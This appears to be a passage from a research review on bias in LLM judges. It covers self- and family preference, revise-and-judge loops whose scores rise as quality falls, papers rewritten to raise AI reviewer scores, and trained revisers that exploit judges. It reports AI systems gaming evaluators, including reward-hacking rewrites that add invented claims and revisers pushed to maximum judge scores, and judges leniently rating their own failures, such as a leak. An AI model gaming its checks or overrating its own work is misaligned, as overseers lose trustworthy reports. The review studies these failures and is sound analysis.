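| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
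| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.10 |

On code, eleven of the twelve judges were more lenient towards their relatives, and Gemma 3 12B was slightly stricter. The own-work ratios were more mixed, and four were statistically indistinguishable from 1. On the instruction benchmark, every family ratio was above 1, but most were so close to 1 that only those of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B were clearly distinguishable from it.

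GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because it passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, compared with 38.0% of its own. Claude Haiku also passed 38% of its own failures, but its ratio is 1.71 because it passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's gap of 36 percentage points is still the widest of any judge in the study, and it rests on a reasonable number of cases, with 128 false acceptances among 337 failed tests. The published interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it treats those tests as independent, although one faulty program can fail many tests at once.

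A more serious problem is that the ratio compares candidates under the same judge, which is the weaker of the two designs. GPT-5 makes few mistakes, and those may be hard for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues found that stronger models' failures tended to be harder to judge. When they kept only the tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model failed, GPT-5's ratio fell to 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 5.5 against Claude Sonnet. These figures come from fewer than 250 tests each and have wide intervals. A majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5, also passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. Much of the factor of 20 therefore probably reflects subtle bugs rather than leniency. A factor of 5 to 12 is a more realistic estimate of GPT-5's leniency, though it may still include some difference in difficulty, since one program can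 fail a test for an obvious reason and another can fail it for a subtle one.

### Favouritism and shared blind spots look alike

Comparing judges on the same failures would deal with the difficulty problem. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. They took 20,394 wrong answers from six open-weight models and had all six judge every answer without being told which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 judgments, and because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance. Their regression controlled for each judge's general leniency and for how acceptable each writer's errors were to all the judges, which let them estimate a judge's extra leniency towards its own errors.

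For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was the model's own. If a judge has a 65% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer to a question, these ratios imply an 81% to 94% chance of accepting an equivalent answer of its own.

This result could come from favouritism or from a shared blind spot, since a model that misread a scan when it answered may misread it again when it judges. Jin and colleagues gave models equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge. The models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 10.5 points could come from a general preference for their own text, or simply from agreement,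 since a model that would give the same answer again tends to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. The 7.1-point difference between the two gaps is evidence that something about the errors adds to the effect, although it was clear in only three of the six models.

The second finding supports the blind-spot explanation more directly. When the models answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases, so they can repeat a mistake even when there is no earlier text to favour.

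The same ambiguity affects the results on code. It matters most when repairing a loop, because hiding the author's style might remove favouritism but won't fix a misread scan or a misunderstood programming problem.

The medical study doesn't test for family preference, because its regression has a term for "same model" but none for "same family". It therefore treats Google's Gemma and MedGemma as unrelated. If those two are lenient towards each other, the same-model estimates for both are too low.

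### Closer relatives usually get more credit

Li and colleagues studied preference leakage, their term for a judge's favouritism towards a model that learned from the judge's own family. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the original models judge the students against one another.

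Their score compares two judges on the same student. They take the student's win rate under the related judge, subtract the average of its win rates under both judges, and divide by that average. They then average the result over the two students. If a student's win rate averaged 50% across the two judges, a score of 23.6% would mean that it wins about 62% of the time under the related judge and 38% under the other.

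For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

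The second row is the most surprising, because the student there is a student of another student, yet it kept nearly all of the advantage. The effect may fade more slowly than the last row suggests, because the older judges were also weaker, and erratic verdicts would lower the score whatever the relationship. Leakage grew with the share of the related model's text in the training data, and it did not appear when the student was only given four of that model's answers as examples in its prompt (−2.7%).

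On code, leniency fell much less when a relative replaced the model itself as judge. The two OpenAI models in Pombal and colleagues' study are each other's only relative, so their ratios show how each judged the other. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures, and GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of the same failures. GPT-oss-120B passed 20% of its own failures, and GPT-5 passed about 22% of them. Both judges passed under 4% of unrelated models' failures. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B as the judge of GPT-5's code would therefore have helped rather little.

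In medical conversations, the two models' leniency towards each other was much weaker. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the HealthBench benchmark. Many of its criteria, such as those on tone, call for opinion, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 passed GPT-oss-120B's failures 1.37 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failures 1.10 times as often. This leniency did not show in the overall scores. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, but it scored GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points too low, and GPT-oss-120B scored GPT-5 2.0 points too low. Overall scores also reflect good work that the judge wrongly marks down, so a judge can pass too many of a related model's failures and still score that model too low.

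### Judges favour text they find predictable

One explanation for family preference is familiarity. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), so its probabilities can also be used to measure how predictable a given text is to that model. In *Who Judges Matters*, the judges gave each token in their own family's responses a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' responses. (These are geometric means, from average log-probabilities of −0.69 and −1.38 over the first 400 characters.) If judges score text higher because it is predictable to them, they would favour their own family's responses even without recognising who wrote them.

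Adding predictability to a regression that already controlled for the candidates' strength, style and length reduced the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The odds advantage of sharing a family with the judge shrank from 35% to 12%, which was still statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to a judge, without one causing the other. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the judge is right to reward. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can also change the other coefficients even if the effect doesn't work through that variable. The researchers themselves describe the drop as an association.

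Pombal and colleagues have evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted the texts it saw into quarters by predictability. In the most predictable quarter, the judges passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as unrelated models'. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on the instruction benchmark, which is consistent with no effect. The method is coarse because nearly all of a judge's own work falls into the most predictable quarter, where it may still be more predictable than the other texts there.

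Changing the text is a better test than adding a variable to a regression. *Beyond the Surface* used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite the answers of two Llama models in the same lively style. The smaller model's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. Li and colleagues used a rewriting model to remove one feature at a time. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, to 9.8% without the formatting and to 11.2% without the original wording. Between Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting reduced it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing the wording made almost no difference. Surface features clearly matter, but some preference remained in every case. A rewrite also changes several things at once, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of predictability.

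Judges may also favour their own work because they recognise it. On code, the nine open-weight judges had an own-work ratio of 1.88 when they identified a program as their own and 0.72 when they did not. But recognition can't be necessary for all favouritism, because Li and colleagues' judges favoured their student models' text even though they were no better than chance at identifying it.

### Null and negative results

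Some judges show no family preference, and a few score related models more strictly. *Play Favorites* has the clearest examples. The researchers had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to a source. Three trained people also rated every answer. A regression predicted each judge's score from the average human score, with terms for the judge's overall leniency, its own answers and answers from related models.

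Judges from the GPT and Claude families scored models from their own family higher than the human ratings warranted. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness. The effects were small, but the models' scores were also close together. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the self-preference was comparable to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judgments date from November 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models from any of these companies.

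The table sets the positive results on relatives next to the others.

| Test | Relatives got extra credit | No clear extra credit, or less | Could it have detected a modest effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Judges Matters*, main run | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Yi | None | Yes |
| *Who Judges Matters*, smaller rerun with unquantised judges | Gemma, Yi | Qwen, Llama | No. Both estimates were positive, and their intervals reached 6 to 8 points |
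| Pombal and colleagues, code | 11 of 12 judges | Gemma 3 12B | Yes, but subtle bugs may inflate the ratios of strong models |
| Pombal and colleagues, instructions | 3 of 12 judges | The other 9 | Not for strong models, which left few failures to judge |
| Pombal and colleagues, medical conversations | GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, all Gemma judges, two Qwen judges | Both Llama judges, both Claude judges, Qwen 3 4B | Yes, but some results depend on the comparison models |
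| *Play Favorites* | GPT, Claude | Llama, Mistral | Probably, if it was as large as GPT's |
| Li and colleagues, students of two different models | GPT-4o with Gemini, Llama with Gemini | GPT-4o with Llama | Only a large one |

*Play Favorites* would probably have detected a preference as large as GPT's in the Llama and Mistral families, since each had two models in the study, as GPT did, and they answered the same prompts. Its positive results deserve some caution because the human raters often disagreed, and noisy ratings can't fully account for quality. A strong family's bias estimate could therefore include some credit that the family earned.

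In medical conversations, the two Llama judges passed their relatives' failures only 0.72 and 0.78 times as often as those of unrelated models. The samples were large, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. For some of the other judges, the choice of comparison models may better explain the results. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's work only with that of similarly good models, Claude Haiku's own-work ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Llama's hardly changed.

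The judge's settings can also affect whether a test finds favouritism. On the instruction benchmark, Claude Sonnet's own-work ratio was 0.98 by default, a null result. With its reasoning effort set to low, medium or high, it judged more accurately but favoured its own work more, with a ratio of about 1.6.

The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama in Li and colleagues' study has at least two possible explanations. Neither judge may have favoured its own student, or the two judges may have similar preferences, as some unrelated models do. With only two judges, a shared preference for both students' text would not show up in the score. A third judge with different preferences could have distinguished between these explanations.

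Llama judges showed the smallest lift in *Who Judges Matters* and no family preference in *Play Favorites*. In medical conversations they favoured other families over their own, but on code they were 20% more likely to pass a failed solution from a related model. A family's fair results on other tasks are therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge on the task at hand.

The smallest useful test needs two families, A and B, with a writer and a judge from each, and a set of drafts that have failed an outside measure. Using *F* for the rate of false acceptance as before, calculate

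[*F*(A, A) − *F*(B, A)] + [*F*(B, B) − *F*(A, B)].

Each bracket compares two judges on the same drafts, so it doesn't matter if one writer's failures are harder to spot. Adding the brackets cancels any difference in the judges' general leniency and leaves the sum of the two families' lifts, which would be about 13 points if each were 6.7. If judges pass around 30% of failed drafts, reliably detecting a 13-point total takes roughly 370 failed drafts from each writer, or fewer if the two judges tend to pass the same ones. With 50 from each, a result near zero would be only weak evidence against favouritism.

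## Track repeated revisions against an outside measure

A revise-and-judge loop usually runs for several rounds. The judge's score is a poor way to decide when to stop, because it can keep rising after the work has started to get worse.

### A simple model of the turning point

The numbers in this example are invented. A first draft has 10 defects, of which the judge can detect 6. In each round, the reviser fixes half of the remaining detectable defects and introduces an average of 0.3 defects that the judge can't detect. The judge's score is 10 minus the number of defects it detects.

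| Round | Visible defects | Invisible defects | True total | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.9 | 5.65 | 9.25 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 5.58 | 9.63 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.5 | 5.69 | 9.81 |

The draft is at its best after round 4. Round 5 removes 0.19 visible defects and adds 0.3 invisible ones, so the score rises by 0.19 even though the draft has 0.11 more defects overall. After ten rounds, the total number of defects is back up to 7.0, almost as high as after the first round, while the score is 9.99.

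A round helps only if it removes more visible defects than it adds invisible ones. If the draft starts with *V* visible defects, the reviser fixes a fraction *f* of them each time and adds *a* invisible ones, then round *n* is worthwhile as long as

*f*·*V*·(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1) > *a*.

In the example, the rounds remove 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19 visible defects. The fifth is the first to remove fewer defects than the 0.3 invisible ones each round adds. If each round added 0.6 invisible defects instead, the best draft would be the third. The number of invisible defects at the start doesn't affect when to stop. With a judge that could see 8 of the 10 original defects, revision would still need to stop after round 4, but the draft would then have 3.7 defects instead of 5.6.

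The total number of defects starts to rise because the reviser keeps rewriting at the same rate when there is little left to fix. If it changed only what was listed in the feedback, it would add fewer new defects as the visible defects ran out, and the total might never rise. This is a reason to ask for small, specific edits in later rounds.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that the same thing can happen even when the test's measurements are accurate. In the proof, a program earns a point for each input it handles successfully, but the test counts only successes within a time limit. Over a series of accepted updates, the program gains *k* fast successes and loses 2*k* slow ones. The measured score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The paper recommends a fixed time limit for routine rounds and an occasional check with a longer one.

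Chance can also raise the score, because many loops keep whichever draft scores highest, and the highest score is partly luck. If the judge's marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-scoring of five equally good drafts will score about 4.7 points too high on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. On 600 held-out items, most rewrites after the first were harmful. When the loop reused the same items to choose between versions, none of the study's acceptance rules reliably improved the final held-out result.

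### The founding experiment: essays marked by people

Pan and colleagues were among the first to compare a loop's scores with human ratings round by round. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long replaced.

The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model acted as both author and judge, with separate instructions for each role. The judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. It also gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

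Twenty-three annotators, each with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, rated the essays using the same rubric as the model. Three of them marked each version, and none saw two versions from the same run. The team also collected marks from an "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric but no access to the history. It saw one essay at a time, and its marks did not influence later drafts.

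With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks and stayed high, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human marks either stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also gave higher marks than the annotators, but the human marks for its essays rose in the later rounds.

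The offline judge had the same weights as the judge in the loop, but its marks stayed close to the human ones, so the weights alone can't explain the inflated scores. In the defect model, a judge overrates a draft because it can't detect certain faults. The essay experiment suggests that a judge in a running conversation may also overlook faults that it would mark down in a fresh one.

One GPT-3.5 run illustrates how this happens. The judge asked for deeper reflection, and the author added two sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the judge repeated its previous six sentences of feedback word for word and added two suggestions.

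### Shared history mattered more than its length

Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three, which gave four settings and 92 runs per model. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge's marks and human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
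| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

A longer history widened the gap only when both roles saw the same history. The mixed settings produced no larger a gap than the setting where both roles saw one round. The researchers suggest that a growing shared dialogue weakens the effect of the instructions that separate the two roles, so both gradually come to misread the rubric in the same way.

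This explanation is a hypothesis. A gap that is significant in one setting and not in another may reflect chance, and each setting had only 23 essays. The team also never paired two different models, so the experiment can't show whether unrelated models with a shared history would drift in the same way. It does support withholding the history from the judge as an easy precaution.

### What newer models do over several rounds

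No later study seems to have repeated this exact design with current models, but several have tested parts of it.

The closest parallel is *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 turned an analysis of rice yields from 28 Japanese fields into advice for farmers, then revised the advice ten times, running further analyses along the way. Twelve crop scientists and fourteen language models scored all eleven versions. Both groups' scores peaked at the third or fourth revision, 30% to 33% above the first version. The scientists' scores then fell below those they had given the first version.

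The model judges gave marks 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did on every criterion, but they ranked the versions in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. Like the offline judge in the essay experiment, they had no part in the revisions. This suggests that a judge outside the loop can help find the turning point even when its marks are too high. However, the study followed only one chain of revisions, so it is weak evidence of where the turning point falls in other tasks. Some of the later rise in scores also did not reflect real improvement, since scores for attention to costs rose with revision although the model had no cost data.

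In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Seven models wrote data science projects, each with scripts that fetched and analysed real data and a short paper on the results. Each model also graded projects by all seven models, including its own, making 49 writer-grader pairs with three runs each. The grader read the files and a report on which scripts had run, then marked 26 rubric items. The writer revised the project twice, each time in a new session.

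The average score rose from 59% to 76%. The share of projects that ran from start to finish rose much less, from 73% to 79%, and reached 80% when the writers revised without feedback. Feedback did improve scores. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which started very low, other models gave final projects an average of 78% with feedback and 74% without it. The rest of the improvement required only more time and another attempt.

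The averages hide opposite trends. Out of 21 projects, the number that ran rose from 11 to 20 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but fell from 17 to 12 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though every writer's average score rose. The graders had the report on which scripts failed, so this wasn't a blind spot. The Gemini projects presumably gained more on other rubric items than they lost for not running. An overall score can therefore rise even as fewer projects meet the most important requirement, so it is safer to track that requirement separately.

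In 44% of the final projects, the writer also identified itself as a model from the wrong developer. A grader could hardly catch this defect unless someone had told it which model wrote the project.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) used real-world results as the outside measure. An agent repeatedly changed a deployed system and judged whether each change was an improvement. It accepted every change that had made the results worse. A stronger model that saw the complete files and was told to reject by default accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Of the changes it accepted, 44% were harmful. These percentages would fit a sample of just 18 changes, so they are rough. The judge's reasons were plausible by the standards of the field, and the paper attributes the judge's errors to a lack of information about real results,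 which stricter instructions wouldn't supply.

### Papers revised to please AI reviewers

Research papers are a useful test case because a text-only rewrite can't improve the underlying experiments. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and asked GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 to rewrite each paper, given an AI review of it. A single rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 on a 10-point scale and cost about 25 cents per paper.

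The rewrites mainly changed the style, adding hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". The more substantive changes mostly added invented material, such as interpretations the results didn't support. Still, some of the papers may have become easier to read, which a reviewer could fairly reward. An analysis of word changes can't show how much of the 0.45 was deserved. A blind comparison by human readers would be better evidence.

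Each additional round of rewriting raises scores by less. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewriting by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average score by 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, and a third round added little. Rewriting by GPT-5.5 raised it by only 0.08 after three rounds. The gains varied a lot between reviewers, so a rising score may partly reflect how well the reviser suits the judge.

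In the updated version of *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek models revised papers in response to reviews by GPT-5.5. The team compared 22 original papers with their revisions and found 174 complaints that were absent from the later reviews and could have been fixed by editing the text. Human annotators judged that the revisions had addressed 81 of these complaints and that the other 93 (53%) still applied to the revised papers.

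The 81 real fixes are evidence that the loop does some good. The 93 others are harder to interpret, because the reviser may have disguised the problems or the reviewer may raise different points each time it reads a paper. Reviewing an unchanged paper twice would show how many complaints disappear by chance, and anyone who counts resolved comments needs that baseline. Revision also didn't always raise the score. GPT-5.5 gave papers about the risks and limitations of AI an average of 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after five rounds.

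The best case for these loops comes from *AppliedScientist* (2026), in which the reviser could also run code and new experiments. The average score of 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53, and the improvement was much smaller without the reviewer's feedback. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the reviser never saw, also scored the revised papers higher. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the gains were real.

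That conclusion is plausible, since new experiments can improve a paper in ways that rewording can't. But the second reviewer is weaker evidence than it seems, because two AI reviewers may reward the same superficial changes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. The figure of 6.53 also comes from the best revision of each paper, so luck may have inflated it.

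In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), revising patent drafts with an AI judge's guidance kept raising that judge's scores, while gains from generic revision levelled off. But the judge agreed well with a professional patent attorney on only some aspects of quality, and weakly on others. The paper treats the rising scores as proof that the reviser can follow the judge's feedback, and leaves open whether an attorney would prefer the result.

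### Why judges go easier on work in their own conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the effect of context. The researchers asked models to rate the same piece of work in different conditions. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it was part of the model's own output, either from an earlier turn or from the same turn as the rating. Models tended to rate the work as more correct or less risky when it was in their own turn.

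One experiment used fixes that GPT-5 wrote for real software problems, and automated tests showed which ones worked. The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well GPT-5's ratings separated working fixes from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

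| Where GPT-5 saw its own fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's turn, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as its rating | 0.89 |

In other words, GPT-5 ranked a failed fix above a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 8% to 11% of the time in its own. The separation got worse because ratings rose more for failed fixes than for working ones. A uniform increase would have left AUROC unchanged.

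When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, its AUROC remained at 0.99, so the position of the text didn't produce this effect by itself. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples from another model may therefore conclude that it works well, then deploy it to rate its own output and get worse results.

Telling a model that it had written the work, or that another model had, usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. Removing a label such as "your draft" is therefore unlikely to help much if the draft stays in the model's own turn. Larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently help either.

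Some individual ratings changed far more than the averages. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. The bias didn't appear for every model on every task, and the researchers didn't test long sessions with many turns.

These results support the general lesson of the essay experiment, but they don't explain all of its findings. Khullar and colleagues changed where the work appeared. In the essay loop, the judge and author were separate instances, and the judge's history also included its own earlier marks and advice. A judge may avoid contradicting that feedback or give credit for following it, and neither study isolates this effect. Leniency towards work in a model's own turn also doesn't explain why the gap disappeared when the judge saw more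 history than the author.

Reviewing in a fresh conversation may also help less than it sounds. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Type of review | F1 |
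|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. Even in a new session, the model found only 27% of the planted errors. These results need replication. Song excluded one set of records after discovering that most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and the remaining records lack the raw model output. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), cites an earlier experiment by Song in which repeated review rounds raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In a loop, each false alarm can prompt an unnecessary rewrite, which can introduce new defects.

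### Finding an error is harder than accepting a fix

A model may know enough to correct an error and still leave it in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

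Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error comes from the user, but only 28% when the error is in its own response. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct the error but didn't use it.

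This blind spot is narrower than the shared ones in the rest of this report, because the model can recognise the error when it appears elsewhere. It is also less common among newer models, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had little or none. Tsui attributes this to training data with many examples of mistakes followed by corrections. A model can correct itself while working and still rate the finished product too highly, so this result is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding on reasoning budgets.

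The 64.5% comes from planted errors and overstates what a new conversation can achieve. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. A judge explicitly told to look for faults might catch more, but many of the remaining errors probably come from gaps in the model's knowledge, which a new conversation can't fill.

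Favouritism could also slow a loop at the next step, if the reviser resisted valid corrections to its own draft. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of this. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and paired each with a small edit that fixed it. A program confirmed the fault and the fix. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

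The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive number would mean that models were more resistant to fixes to their own drafts. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected a fix to its own draft, it named a supposed flaw in the edit. One, for example, objected that the new wording spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme.

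The comparison is weakened by how much the models that judged other models' drafts varied in strictness. Their rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they saw, while every author's rate was between 14% and 18%. A strict comparison model could therefore hide some of an author's resistance. The study also used only mid-range models and simple instructions. Resistance might be stronger where a correction is a matter of opinion, such as a change to an essay's tone.

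These findings are compatible because they concern different steps in the loop. Models often miss errors in their own work and can rate it too generously, but they seem willing to make a specific, valid correction when someone points it out. The defect model assumes this pattern, in which the reviser steadily fixes the faults the judge reports and the unreported ones remain. This suggests that effort is better spent finding faults than persuading the reviser to fix them.

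Starting a new conversation for each verdict still helps, but it can't show when the drafts have started getting worse. The person running the loop should save every version and apply the outside measure to several of them, including the first. If they measure only the final draft, they can mistake a loop that peaked at round 3 and then declined for one that improved slowly throughout.

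## Check what happens when the reviser is trained on the judge's scores

When a reviser works within a conversation, a mistake by the judge affects one piece of work. If a developer trains the reviser on the judge's scores, the mistake changes the reviser's weights and carries over to other prompts. The essay experiment showed that scores can diverge from quality without any training, but training repeats the pressure to score well over thousands of answers.

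Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The reviser writes several answers to a prompt, often eight, usually from scratch rather than by revising a draft. The judge scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. An answer that scored well because the judge misread it gets the same boost as one that deserved that score.

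Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks down the judge's pass rate in a way that shows how it can rise. Suppose a share *q* of the answers is right, and the judge passes a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The pass rate is

*R* = *q*·*t* + (1 − *q*)·*f*.

Suppose 70% of the reviser's answers are correct (*q*), and the judge passes 90% of correct answers (*t*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*). The judge then passes 72% of all answers. Training could raise that pass rate to 78% either by raising *q* to 80% or by leaving *q* unchanged and raising *f* to 50%. The pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − *q*, so a reviser that is usually wrong has the most room for a false gain.

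How *f* can rise depends on the judge:

- A fixed judge keeps the same weights throughout. Its false acceptance rate rises only if the reviser's wrong answers shift towards the kinds it accepts.
- A judge that is in training too can also change its standards. If its training rewards agreement with the reviser, accepting everything may be the easiest way to earn the reward.
- A judge that shares the reviser's weights changes with every update to the reviser. It can become more permissive even if the answers stay the same.

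### Revisers exploit fixed judges from any family

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a Llama model and two Qwen models against fixed judges based on Qwen3. The judges had first learned to imitate scores from a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the reference judge. When the training judges gave scores without reasoning first, most revisers eventually earned the maximum score from them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. This happened to the Llama reviser as well as to the two Qwen revisers, which come from the same family as the judges. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

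Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, comes closest to testing whether exploitation is worse when the judge is related to the reviser. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using judges from three model families. The judges did not see the correct answers. The table shows the results for the smallest reviser, with 0.5 billion parameters. AUROC measures how well each judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training.

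| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |

Among the three largest judges, the one related to the reviser was fooled least, probably because it was the most accurate to begin with. If kinship were the main danger, one would expect it to have been fooled most. Across all 12 pairings of reviser and judge, more accurate judges were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69). But the model families differ in training data and mathematical skill as well as in kinship to the reviser, so the study can't separate the effects of these factors. No study so far seems to have varied kinship while holding the judge's accuracy constant.

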